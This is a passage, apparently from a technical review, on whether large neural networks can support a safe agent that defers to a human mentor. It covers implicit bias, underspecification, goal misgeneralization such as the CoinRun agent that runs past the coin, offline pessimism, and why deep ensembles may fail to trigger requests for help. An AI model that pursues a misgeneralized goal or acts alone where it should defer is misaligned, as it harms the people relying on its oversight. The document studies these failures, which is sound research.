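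These bumps hardly affect the average error. Suppose the mentor watches 15 gauges that each read from 0 to 1, and opening the valve is fatal only inside a cube with sides of 0.1. If the readings are spread evenly, one in 10¹⁵ falls inside. A network that always predicts safety has an average error of 10⁻¹⁵ but is completely wrong inside the cube.

Avoiding a single catastrophe therefore requires more than a low average error on the training data. As with the imitator, even rare mistakes become likely over a long enough run. An agent that picks the action with the highest predicted value will also favor actions whose value the network overestimates, even if those actions are rare in the training data. A guarantee that holds at every input protects against both problems.

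A mentor-deferring agent can ask for help, so it only has to be right where it acts alone. But it can't detect a bump in the target function from data outside the bump. Berner and colleagues' bound also covers learners that choose each sample after seeing the earlier answers, so choosing better questions doesn't remove the problem.

Choosing questions in sequence helps when earlier answers contain clues. Kratsios and colleagues construct tasks in which each small bump lies inside a larger one. Finding the larger bump narrows the search, and networks of limited size can exploit this, whereas an isolated bump on flat ground provides no such clue.

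The local generalization assumption of Plaut and colleagues makes the problem easier by excluding very narrow dangerous regions, but the problem still gets harder as the number of dimensions grows. A grid with a spacing of 0.1 over 15 gauges has about 10¹⁵ points.

Berner and colleagues also tested ordinary training, using random networks with one or three inputs as the targets to be learned. Across 8,640 runs with up to 100,000 samples each, worst-case errors were clearly larger than average errors, and with one input they seemed to stop improving. In one example with 100 samples, the largest error was about ten times the average because the target network had spikes between the samples. This failure is much milder than the theorem allows. The theorem guarantees only that every algorithm does badly on at least one network in the class. Whether algorithms would also do badly on typical networks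 is an open question.

Berner and colleagues point out that knowing more about the function being learned could help. For example, if designers knew that a polynomial closely approximated the mentor's policy, they could fit the polynomial and then convert it into a network. The guarantee would then depend on what they knew about the mentor, and a larger network would not strengthen it.

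## How training fills the gaps in the data

When many functions fit a network's training data, the starting weights, architecture and optimizer determine which one training returns. This selection uses no further evidence about the mentor.

### Two gauges that always agree

Suppose two gauges measure the pressure in the same pipe, and the mentor sets the valve using only the first. The agent's model is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the readings. The mentor's rule has weights (1, 0), so realizability holds exactly. The gauges always agree during training, and the only training input is (1, 1), with a target of 1.

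Any two weights that add up to 1 fit this example. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the error times that weight's input. Both inputs are 1, so both weights always change by the same amount.

1. From (0, 0), the weights rise together until they reach (½, ½).
2. If the second gauge then fails and the input is (1, 0), the model predicts ½. The mentor would choose 1.
3. From other starting weights (a, b), the difference a − b never changes. Training ends at w₁ = ½ + (a − b)/2 and w₂ = ½ − (a − b)/2.
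4. If a and b are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the prediction at (1, 0) has an average of ½ and a standard deviation of σ/√2.

All these models predict exactly 1 at (1, 1), and their spread at (1, 0) comes entirely from the starting weights. The right answer at (1, 0) is about seven standard deviations from the average prediction when σ = 0.1, but well within the range of predictions when σ = 1. An agent that asks its mentor when its models disagree might therefore ask when σ = 1 but not when σ = 0.1, although the evidence is the same. More copies of (1, 1) would not change this, however many were added, but one example at (1, 0) would determine both weights.

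### Small weights and wide margins

For a linear model with more weights than examples, gradient descent from zero always ends at the fit with the smallest *norm*, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights. That sum is ½ for (½, ½) and 1 for the mentor's rule. A very wide network that stays close to its linear approximation behaves similarly, except that the norm measures how far the weights have moved from their starting values.

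In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied *classification*, where the model chooses between labels. They used linear models trained with the logistic loss on data that a straight boundary can separate. The loss has no minimum at any finite weights, so the weights grow forever, but their direction converges to the *maximum-margin* solution, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as the counterpart of the minimum-norm result, since in both cases training selects one solution among infinitely many that fit.

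*Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) points out that the final direction of the weights doesn't depend on their starting values. But the gap between the current direction and the final one shrinks only as 1/log t, where t is the number of steps. Halving the gap therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

Suppose the gauges now show how far the pressure is above or below normal. The training data are (1, 1), where the mentor opened the valve, and (−1, −1), where the mentor shut it. The maximum-margin direction gives both gauges equal weight. At (1, −2), the mentor would follow the first gauge and open the valve, but the trained model adds the readings, gets a negative number and keeps the valve shut. Longer training makes the model more confident. In the regression example, models trained from different random starts still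 disagreed somewhat, which could have prompted the agent to ask the mentor, but here every start eventually leads to the same wrong answer.

In 2020, Lyu and Li extended the maximum-margin result to a class of deep networks called homogeneous networks. Their result describes the fit that training tends toward, but whether that fit matches the mentor's rule depends on the mentor.

### Why a preference for simple functions helps

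Large networks could not generalize without some implicit bias. Mingard, Rees and colleagues show this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), using functions that map seven yes-or-no values to one. There are 128 possible inputs and about 3 × 10³⁸ such functions. Their ten-layer network can represent every one of these functions, and they trained it on 64 of the inputs. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, one for each way of labeling the other 64 inputs. A learner that picks one of these at random does no better than chance on the inputs it hasn't seen.

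The network did much better when the target was simple. To find out why, Mingard and colleagues set the network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded the function each setting produced. A function's probability fell exponentially with its complexity, which they estimated from how well its table of outputs compresses. The number of functions grows exponentially with complexity, and in their standard network the two effects roughly canceled, so random weights were about as likely to give a function of low complexity as one of high complexity.

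This explanation goes back to *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018). Mingard and colleagues tested it by drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution, which weakened the bias and made complex functions more common. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but that was too little to offset the number of complex ones. The network predicted simple targets much less accurately.

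Most of this preference seems to come from the architecture and the distribution of starting weights, and less of it from the optimizer. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) compared ordinary training with Bayesian inference that uses the same distribution of starting weights as its prior. Training found all the functions that the Bayesian method gave a high probability.

Further results from Mingard and colleagues bear on the capacity argument. They limited the complexity of the functions a learner could return, then raised the limit. Once the limit was high enough to include the target, raising it further barely changed how well the standard network did. They also found that the function the standard network learned most often was typically simpler than the target. Training may therefore drop a mentor's rare exceptions, such as the one on the 20-switch panel. For very complex targets, every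 network did poorly.

### When the simple function is the wrong one

A preference for simplicity is harmful when a simple feature and a complicated one both predict the mentor's answers in training but later give different predictions. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets with two such features. In one, each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class.

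The trained networks used only the digit. When Shah and colleagues shuffled the photographs among the images, the networks' outputs barely changed. When they shuffled the digits instead, accuracy fell to 50 percent, which is chance. The networks also stayed confident when the photograph contradicted the digit.

In another dataset, the simple feature was noisy and allowed at most 95 percent accuracy, while each of 49 more complicated features allowed 100 percent. The networks still relied on the simple one. Combining several trained networks did not solve the problem, because they all ignored the same features. Shah and colleagues proved that networks with one hidden layer behave this way on a simplified dataset, and *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later gave a rigorous general definition of the effect for such networks.

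On these datasets, a boundary that used all the features would have had a wider margin than the one training produced, which shows that the maximum-margin theorem is a poor guide to what ordinary networks learn. However, the datasets make the contrast between features unusually sharp, so they don't show how often it arises in practice.

### Equal scores and different behavior

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. These models can behave very differently on data from elsewhere.

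The first example from D'Amour and colleagues satisfies realizability by construction, because they simulated an epidemic with a standard model and then fitted that same model to the early case counts. The model has two unknowns, the rate β at which an infected person infects others and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early on, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so the early data determine only this difference. A disease with β = 1.1 and D = 1 grows at 0.1 per day, and so does one with β = 0.15 and D = 20. The first peaks with about 0.4 percent of the population infected at once, and the second with about 30 percent. In their simulations, the starting value of D in gradient descent determined the forecast.

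In one experiment, 50 image classifiers differed only in their random seed. They averaged about 75.9 percent on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7 percent on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's ordinary score did not reliably predict its score on the distorted images. In a medical experiment, ten models learned to detect eye disease in photographs from four types of camera. Two of these models had nearly identical calibration on all four types, but clearly differed on a fifth type that was missing from the training data.

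A designer therefore can't check how a network has filled the gaps by measuring its accuracy on held-out answers from the mentor.

### The coin at the end of the level

An agent that learns from rewards can end up competently pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated this experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. They trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, rewarding it only for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level.

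When the coin was placed at random, the agent usually ran past it to the end. It still avoided the obstacles, so it had kept its skill. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned exactly the same reward in training, and the agent had learned something closer to the second. The coin still had some effect on its behavior, since the agent missed it somewhat less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible.

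The network also contained a *critic*, a part that estimates future reward. The critic was trained together with the part that chooses actions, on the same data, but the two learned different wrong goals. The critic assigned the highest values to positions next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it kept going right and passed through, although the critic assigned a higher value to stopping there.

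Placing coins randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels added enough coverage to make the agent go for the coin far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that another agent learned the right goal by continuing to train in the test levels without any reward, which also adds coverage.

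Later work showed that 2 percent is not a general rule. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues trained agents in three maze games and varied the share of levels in which the intended goal and a simpler substitute led to different behavior. In two of the games, standard training produced the wrong goal until this share reached about 10 percent. In the third, about 1 percent was enough to produce the intended goal.

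A proof also shows why rare cases are a problem. If rewards are scaled so that an agent can lose at most 1 per level, an agent with the wrong goal loses at most α on average, where α is the share of levels that distinguish that goal from the right one. Training that stops within ε of the best average reward can therefore return this agent whenever α is no larger than ε.

One remedy is to let an adversary choose the training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible performance. If this training came within ε of its optimum, the agent would perform within ε of the best possible on any mix of the available levels. In practice, the method usually needed far fewer revealing levels than standard training. It did worse than standard training in one game, where the adversary's estimates of the shortfall were unreliable. The method assumes that the agent can practice in the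 revealing levels, for example in a simulator, and receive correct rewards there.

The newest of these experiments suggests that how agents fill gaps is partly predictable. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach objects with particular shapes and colors, then offered them pairs of objects in 276 new combinations. Training did not determine which object an agent should choose, but a model that gave each object a single score per agent correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 percent of held-out test pairs.

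Shape usually influenced these agents' choices more than color did. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in a different maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. A designer therefore can't assume that a preference found in one setup will hold in another. Brown and Young also found that goals from a first stage of training persisted through a second stage with a different goal. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned much less about what was new in the second goal. If a mentor-deferring agent showed the same effect, its early training would limit how much it learned from the mentor's later corrections.

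### What pessimism needs from the data

*Offline reinforcement learning* addresses the gaps directly. The agent learns from a fixed record of past episodes and can't try anything new before it is deployed. To avoid choosing actions that look good only because it has overestimated them, a pessimistic agent replaces each estimate with a cautious lower one. A single decision shows why this works:

1. Let r(a) be the true value of action a, and let L(a) be the agent's lower estimate. Suppose L(a) is never above r(a).
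2. The agent picks the action â with the highest lower estimate. If a* is the best action, then r(â) ≥ L(â) ≥ L(a*).
3. The agent's loss, r(a*) − r(â), is therefore at most r(a*) − L(a*).

The loss depends only on how well the agent can estimate the value of the best action. The agent can know almost nothing about the other actions, as long as its lower estimates of their values are low enough.

When a task has many steps, the record has to include the situations the best policy leads to. The *concentrability coefficient*, κ, measures how well it covers them. For each step, state and action, one divides the probability that the best policy reaches that state and takes that action by the same probability for the policy that produced the record. κ is the largest of these ratios. If the best policy uses a relief valve in one episode in 100 and the record shows this in one episode in 10,000,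 κ is at least 100. If the record never shows it, κ is infinite.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2023), in *VIPeR*, proved a guarantee of this kind for overparameterized networks. Their algorithm adds random noise to the recorded rewards, trains a network on the result, and repeats this several times with fresh noise. The lowest prediction among the networks serves as the lower estimate. With high probability, the agent's expected total reward falls short of the best policy's by at most about

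κ · H^(5/2) · d̃ / √K,

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. K is the number of recorded episodes and H is the number of steps in each, with a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. d̃ is the effective dimension, which also appears in the NeuralUCB bound.

The bound has no term for a gap between the truth and the best network because Nguyen-Tang and Arora assume *completeness*, which requires more than realizability. For any way of valuing the next state, an infinitely wide network with norm at most B must be able to represent the immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows. They call this mild, because such networks can approximate any continuous function if B is large enough. The proof then replaces the infinitely wide network with a very wide finite one, which adds little error.

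Widening the network does not change κ, however. With ten steps per episode, an effective dimension of 10 and κ = 1, the formula falls to 1 after about ten million episodes. With κ = 100, it takes about 100 billion, because the number of episodes grows with the square of κ. If κ is infinite, the bound gives no guarantee for a network of any size.

The guarantee can also fail if the effective dimension is too large. In the worst case, this dimension grows slightly faster than √K, so the bound never shrinks, although Nguyen-Tang and Arora note that the dimension can be much smaller in practice. They also cite a 2021 result by Foster, Krishnamurthy and others, which indicates that realizability and strong coverage of the whole environment are not enough for efficient offline learning. This is why proofs in this area add assumptions such as completeness.

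The size of the noise matters for the same reason σ did in the two-gauge example. Where the record has no data, the trained networks differ only because of the noise the algorithm adds. If that noise is too small, even the lowest prediction can be too high, and the first step of the argument fails. The theorem therefore requires the noise to grow with B, so the designers again need to know roughly how complicated the truth is. The theorem also sets the number of networks, which is about 120 for ten steps, a million state-action combinations, and δ = 0.01.

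Nguyen-Tang and Arora tested their method on three nonlinear bandit problems, using networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. Ensembles of 10 or 20 networks worked best among the sizes they compared. The method beat every alternative they tested, including a network that used no pessimism. These are good results for average reward, but the experiments didn't measure whether the lowest prediction stays below the true value in a rare and dangerous situation.

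The three-step argument also works if a* is the action the mentor would take, because the agent chooses the action with the highest lower estimate. If the mentor produced the record, the ratios for the mentor's policy are all 1. A pessimistic agent can then hope to match the mentor without any data on what the mentor avoids. It still needs enough episodes to include the mentor's responses to rare events, and its lower estimates must be reliable where it has no data.

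### Whether broad pretraining closes the gaps

Developers usually pretrain modern networks on huge collections of text or images, then adapt them to a task. Defenders of large networks can reply that this pretraining covers far more situations than any mentor could, so few real gaps remain.

The image classifiers give this reply some support. D'Amour and colleagues also tested 30 copies of a larger model that had been pretrained on about 300 million images. On ObjectNet, which contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, these copies averaged 52 percent accuracy, compared with 26 percent for the models trained from scratch. Pairs of the pretrained copies disagreed on 25 percent of the photographs, compared with 51 percent for pairs of the models trained from scratch. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the extra data from that of the larger model.

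Pretraining made two models disagree less often, but the calculated minimum for shared errors stayed the same. Two pretrained copies agreed on 75 percent of the photographs and could both have been right on at most 52 percent, so they gave the same wrong answer on at least 23 percent. The same calculation gives at least 23 percent for the models trained from scratch. An agent that asked its mentor only when two such models disagreed would ask half as often after pretraining, with no guarantee of fewer shared mistakes.

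Experiments from 2025 and 2026 bear on the reply only indirectly, since none of them varied the breadth of pretraining. Brown and Young found that agents trained on a wider variety of features later pursued a wider variety of objects, which suggests that breadth carries over. They also found that early goals persisted, so unwanted tendencies may carry over too.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) showed in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that a pretrained model can have an ability and not use it. They took a small language model that could already answer about 65 percent of a set of multiple-choice questions and taught it to imitate two characters. Alice answered questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, while Bob did the reverse. The same questions appeared under both labels. After this training, the model played each character about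 half the time and scored 40 percent under either label.

They then rewarded the model for correct answers to questions labeled A. Its accuracy rose to 63 percent on those questions and fell to zero on the same questions labeled B. Training had made the model play Alice almost every time. Barzdukas and colleagues saw the same pattern in other models, including one with 27 billion weights.

They built this failure on purpose and say it may not resemble natural ones. But their mathematical analysis applies to any model that acts as a mixture of fixed policies. Reward training removes the policies that score below the best. Among those that tie for the best score, it increases the lead of whichever started ahead. So when the training data can't distinguish between two policies, as with the two gauges, the model's starting point determines which one training favors.

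Pretraining can still make that starting point much better. A model that has read about faulty gauges may guess that operators trust one gauge over another, and it may recognize that a disagreement between gauges is unusual. But it can learn which gauge this particular mentor trusts only from answers the mentor gave when the gauges disagreed, and if the gauges have always agreed, there are no such answers.

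## What an ensemble of large networks represents

Training a network once gives one way of generalizing from the data, but a top set should contain every plausible one. Nobody can list every network that fits a mentor's answers, so practical agents usually train a deep ensemble and treat its members as the top set. This works only if the members disagree in situations where the data don't determine the right answer.

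Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced the method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) as a simpler alternative to Bayesian methods. The members usually differ in both their starting weights and the order of their training examples, and the computation required grows in proportion to the number of members. According to *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024), five members did much better than one in the original experiments, while going beyond ten helped little.

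Intuitively, all the members of the ensemble have to give similar answers near the training data but can disagree elsewhere. If data covered every situation, they would all converge on the same predictions, so any remaining disagreement should show where data are missing.

### Many networks or one wide one

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, tested this intuition on a simplified network with one hidden layer. The hidden units are random and stay fixed, and training changes only the output weights θ. With D units, the network computes

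h(x) = (θ₁φ(ω₁, x) + … + θ_Dφ(ω_D, x)) / √D,

where φ(ω, x) is the response of a unit with random weights ω to the input x. There are more units than training examples (D > N), so many settings of θ fit the data exactly. Gradient descent from zero picks the one with the smallest norm. The members of an ensemble differ only in their random units.

As D grows, a single model of this kind approaches a fixed function, h_∞. Dern and colleagues prove that the average of infinitely many models of any fixed width D > N equals h_∞ exactly. The theorem assumes mild conditions on the random units. ReLU units narrowly violate one of them, but smooth approximations to ReLU satisfy it. The result also holds approximately if training slightly penalizes large weights.

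The meaning of the members' disagreement follows in three steps:

1. The variance of the members' predictions at x is their average squared distance from their mean.
2. By the theorem, that mean is h_∞(x).
3. The variance is therefore the average squared difference between a member's prediction and that of an infinitely wide model.

So the disagreement among the networks measures how much a prediction would change if the designer made the network wider. It need not reflect how little we can learn about the mentor from the data.

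Earlier theorists usually assumed that the units' responses to different inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. In that case the variance would be

r²(x) · yᵀK⁻¹y / (D − N − 1),

where y is the list of training labels and K contains the kernel values for pairs of training inputs. The term r²(x) is the posterior variance of a *Gaussian process*, a standard Bayesian model of an unknown function. It is zero at the training inputs and usually grows away from them. An ensemble would then rank situations by uncertainty exactly as this Bayesian model does.

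Dern and colleagues drop the Gaussian assumption because it doesn't fit real units. A ReLU unit with few weights responds to enough training inputs to reveal those weights, which determine its response to any new input. Its responses to old and new inputs therefore lack the independence that the formula requires. The researchers give a small counterexample in which two new inputs with the same r² have ensemble variances that differ by a factor of 16/9. They conclude that, in general, the variance has neither a Bayesian nor a standard frequentist interpretation.

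Even the Gaussian formula has two drawbacks for an agent that asks for help. With six training examples, widening the models from 200 units to 2,000 cuts the variance to about a tenth, although r² stays the same and the agent has learned nothing new. The variance also depends on the labels. Suppose the mentor kept the valve shut in every training example, making every label 0. Output weights of zero fit these data and have the smallest possible norm, so every member predicts "shut" at every reading, and the agent never asks for help because the members never disagree. A Gaussian process with the same data would still be uncertain about unfamiliar readings.

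Dern and colleagues fitted 10,000 ReLU models with 200 units each to six points from a sine curve. Their average was indistinguishable from the infinitely wide model, but their variance followed a clearly different pattern from the Gaussian process's. This equivalence between the average and the infinitely wide model failed numerically in a test where many training points lay very close together.

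They also trained ordinary three-layer networks on 12,000 examples of California house prices. Once the networks in an ensemble were wide enough to be overparameterized, a large ensemble made predictions similar to those of one large network and was about as accurate as a single network with the same total number of weights. Contrary to the theory, two large ensembles made more similar errors than two large single networks did, possibly because very large networks are less stable to train. The theory also leaves out learning in a real network's hidden units.

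### Disagreement about unfamiliar images

The theory grew out of an earlier experimental result. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, divided an ensemble's uncertainty into the average uncertainty of its members and the disagreement between them. They measured uncertainty as one minus the sum of the squared label probabilities. Suppose two members give the first of two labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.5, which average 0.34. The ensemble averages their predictions to get 0.7, which has an uncertainty of 0.42. The disagreement is the 0.08 by which this exceeds the members' average uncertainty.

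Abe and colleagues trained ten ensembles of five networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and three ensembles on the larger ImageNet. As expected, the members disagreed more about images from other sources, but each member was also less certain about those images. When they compared images on which the members had the same average uncertainty, disagreement was nearly the same for familiar and unfamiliar images, with differences that were a few percentage points or statistically insignificant. In a separate demonstration, exact Bayesian inference did show more disagreement about unfamiliar inputs at the same average uncertainty, so they advise against treating ensemble members as true samples from a posterior.

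This is a problem if the members are all confident in a situation unlike anything in their training data. Judging by these results, they will disagree about as little as in a familiar situation where they are equally confident. The agent then has no extra reason to ask the mentor.

Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four networks with a single wider network that did equally well overall. Both improved on a single small network, and largely on the same images. The correlation between their per-image improvements was 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on images from a new test set. This fits the later theorem that disagreement reflects the effect of added capacity.

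### Less disagreement in larger networks

If disagreement measures the effect of added capacity, it should shrink as networks grow. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, calls this decline "epistemic uncertainty collapse" and first explains it with groups of networks. Suppose a designer averages the predictions within each group and then measures how much the averages disagree. Averaging M independent predictions divides their variance by M, so the averages from groups of 12 have a twelfth of the variance of single networks' predictions. The individual networks still disagree as much as before, but comparing the averages misses most of that disagreement because it is within the groups.

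Kirsch tested this by dividing 24 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 into groups. As the groups grew from one network to twelve, they disagreed less with one another about photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data. Their disagreement also became somewhat less reliable for telling these photographs apart from images like those in the training data.

Kirsch hypothesizes that one wide network already acts like an ensemble because its layers average over many units. To test this, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks, at various widths, on handwritten digits. Wider networks were about as accurate as narrow ones but disagreed less with each other, both about digits and about pictures of clothing. Even so, the wider networks' disagreement was slightly better at separating clothing from digits.

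The effect on an agent therefore depends on how it decides when to ask. An agent that asks whenever disagreement exceeds a fixed threshold would ask less often after an upgrade to wider networks, and its accuracy on familiar data would not reveal the change. The designers could lower the threshold, but they would need examples of the unfamiliar situations that matter to choose the new value. On other data, even the ranking may get worse. Kirsch cites a study by Fellaji and Pennerath in which wider networks trained on CIFAR-10 became significantly worse at recognizing when images were unfamiliar.

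If a wide network contains a hidden ensemble, it should be possible to extract that ensemble. Kirsch took one wide network trained on digits and selected ten subsets of its weights, favoring subsets that differed from one another but still classified the training digits well. The ten sub-networks disagreed with one another nearly as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width did. However, the sub-networks were worse than the original network at recognizing images of clothing as unfamiliar. A related method gave mixed results on large pretrained image models.

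Kirsch notes that these results are consistent with the hypothesis but don't prove it. Kirsch also describes, as speculation, a link to the neural tangent kernel, under which infinitely wide networks can reach the same function from every random start. This argument works only if the untrained networks output roughly zero. Otherwise their random starting functions leave some disagreement after training, as the starting weights did in the two-gauge example.

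### What ensembles do capture

Other researchers are more favorable to ensembles. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2021), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, separate the variation due to the particular sample of training data from the variation due to randomness in training. Under their assumptions, the variance of the average prediction of m networks is

data part + (training part)/m.

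If the data part and the training part of the variance both equal 1 for a single network, the total variance is 1.2 for an ensemble of five and 1.01 for an ensemble of a hundred. All members train on the same data, so their disagreement reflects only the training part. To estimate the data part, Huang and colleagues propose splitting the data into a few batches and training on each, which takes about as much computation as training an ensemble. In a note added in 2023, they say that some of their assumptions appear too restrictive in practice and that their later paper avoids them.

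Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that the training part is usually larger than the data part. They used a *bootstrap*, which imitates new samples of data by randomly reweighting the training examples. For CIFAR-10, they made 25 reweighted datasets and trained 25 networks on each. They estimated the data part by comparing the networks' average predictions across datasets, and the training part by comparing networks trained on the same dataset.

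The data part was 11 percent as large as the training part on CIFAR-10, 30 percent on ImageNet and 37 percent on news articles. It was 66 percent on skin lesion images, with only 900 training images. An ordinary deep ensemble's disagreement was 84 to 98 percent as large as the training part, and it ranked the test examples in almost the same order. Jain and Bates also prove that the full bootstrap estimate converges to a standard Bayesian measure of epistemic uncertainty as the amount of data grows, so an ensemble would capture most of a well-founded estimate.

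This is a good reason to trust ensembles on inputs like those in the training data. But the proof assumes that the class contains the truth and that enough data would determine the network's weights. Jain and Bates concede that both assumptions can seem "tenuous" for deep networks. The second fails when an agent considers an untried action, because more data of the same kind would never show what the action does. Reweighting the data doesn't help either, because it adds no new situations.

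Jain and Bates suggest that people who want less uncertainty may gain more from a larger ensemble than from more data. This is a reason for caution when an agent has a mentor, because a larger ensemble gives a steadier average but no new information about what the mentor would do.

### Adding disagreement on purpose

Designers can also create disagreement deliberately. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add a second network to each member. This network has random weights that never change, so member k predicts

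f_k(x) + β · p_k(x),

where f_k is the trainable network, p_k is the fixed one, and β sets the size of the random part. Training adjusts f_k until the sum fits a slightly altered copy of the data. Near the data, f_k learns to cancel the random part. Elsewhere it has no reason to cancel it exactly, so the members' predictions differ.

Osband and colleagues prove that this procedure gives exact samples from the Bayesian posterior for linear models with Gaussian priors and noise, but there is no such proof for deep networks. The method does address the problem with the valve that was always shut. Osband and colleagues point out that without random priors, an ensemble that has never seen a reward "may simply learn to predict zero" everywhere.

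They tested the method on tasks where an agent must explore to find a reward. In one, the agent chooses between two actions at each of N steps. Only one of the 2ᴺ possible sequences earns the reward, and most steps towards it carry a small penalty. With an ensemble of 20 members and random priors, learning time grew roughly as N³ for N up to 60. Ensembles without the added networks did much worse on long tasks, even when training kept each member's weights close to their starting values. In a harder version of a standard pole-balancing task, only the agent with random priors ever earned a positive total reward.

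*The Neural Testbed* (2021) also reports that random priors were crucial for improving an ensemble's joint predictions, which cover several inputs at once. But the prior functions came from the same process that generated the data, an advantage designers rarely have. In *Diverse Priors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Li (2023) made the prior networks as different as possible rather than random, and their agents learned from fewer attempts.

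Osband and colleagues explain their results by saying that when the agent reaches a new state, some member must value it highly enough to make it worth exploring. A pessimistic agent instead needs a member that values a dangerous action low enough to deter the agent. If it has no such member, it may cause a disaster, which is worse than the missed reward that an explorer risks.

### A member that predicts disaster

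The proof for the pessimistic agent relies on μ_E, the model that matches the truth until an untried event and then predicts zero reward. An ensemble that replaces the top set therefore needs a member that fits all the data and predicts disaster after the untried action. None of these experiments tested for such a member, so we can only infer whether ordinary training produces one.

An ensemble of large networks probably doesn't include a member that predicts disaster from an untried action. All the members train on the same data, which contain no disasters, so predicting one doesn't improve their fit. If implicit bias favors simple functions or small norms, training is less likely to produce a network that predicts normal rewards for everything except one untried action. Members with the same architecture also tend to share blind spots, as Shah and colleagues found when they combined networks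 that all ignored the same features.

The small size of ensembles makes this worse. Suppose networks trained from different random starts predict an average reward of 0.5 for the untried action, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that a disaster means a reward of 0. If the predictions follow a bell curve, only about one network in 3.5 million predicts a disaster. About one in 700,000 ensembles of five would include such a network. Wider networks would make this even rarer if their predictions varied less.

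Drawing the members from an exact posterior would help only if μ_E had substantial weight. In the earlier example its prior weight was 10⁻⁸, so an ensemble would need about 300 million members for a 95 percent chance of including it. After a warm-up that raised the true model's weight to one half, μ_E would have a weight of 0.5 percent, and about 600 members would be enough. Training 600 small networks is feasible, but this estimate relies on the generous assumption that μ_E starts with a hundredth of the true model's weight. Designers can include less likely models in a theoretical top set by raising β, but with an ensemble they have to train more networks.

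Random priors are more promising, but they work best when the dangerous action looks unfamiliar. Suppose the ensemble members are exact samples from a Gaussian process whose prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the mentor has demonstrated one safe action with a value of 1.

- If the kernel treats an untried action as unrelated to the safe one, half the members give it a value of zero or less. An ensemble of 20 would almost certainly include at least one of these.
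- If the kernel value between the two actions is 0.99, the members' predictions for the untried action average 0.99, with a standard deviation of 0.14. Zero is seven standard deviations away, so only about one member in a trillion predicts it.

An agent with random priors would therefore be cautious about anything that looked new, including harmless actions, but would be poorly protected from a dangerous action that closely resembled a safe one. Plaut and colleagues' local generalization assumption would rule out such an action.

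Designers could instead create the missing member by training some networks on the mentor's data plus invented examples in which untried actions end in disaster. But someone would have to decide which untried actions to include. If the examples left out the dangerous action, the networks might not predict its consequences. Covering every untried action would make the agent ask its mentor before doing anything new.

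## Bayesian posteriors over networks, and networks trained to output them

An ensemble contains only a few of the networks that fit the data. Bayes' rule gives a weight to every network that fits the data, including any that predict a disaster from an untried action, so more exact inference might include networks that ensembles miss. Some researchers sample networks from the posterior as exactly as they can, and others train a single network to output the posterior's predictions directly.

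### What the posterior keeps from the prior

In a *Bayesian neural network*, the designer gives each weight a prior distribution, usually a bell curve centered on zero. Each setting of the weights computes one function, so the prior over weights determines a prior over functions. The *Bayesian model average* is the mixture of all the settings' predictions, weighted by the posterior.

If two parameter settings make the same predictions on all the training data, the ratio of their posterior weights equals the ratio of their prior weights, as with μ and μ_E.

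In the two-gauge example, the training data determine the sum of the two weights but not their difference, which keeps its prior spread. If each weight has a prior standard deviation of σ, then once the second gauge fails, the exact posterior gives the same average prediction and the same spread as training from random starts did. With a small σ, exact inference would therefore not make the agent any more likely to ask, and only a wider prior would.

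### Sampling the posterior almost exactly

Real networks are not linear, and for years researchers could only guess how exact inference would behave in them. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) measured this in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, using a large amount of computation to run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). HMC simulates a particle moving over a surface defined by the posterior probability and records its positions. Given enough time, these positions are true samples from the posterior.

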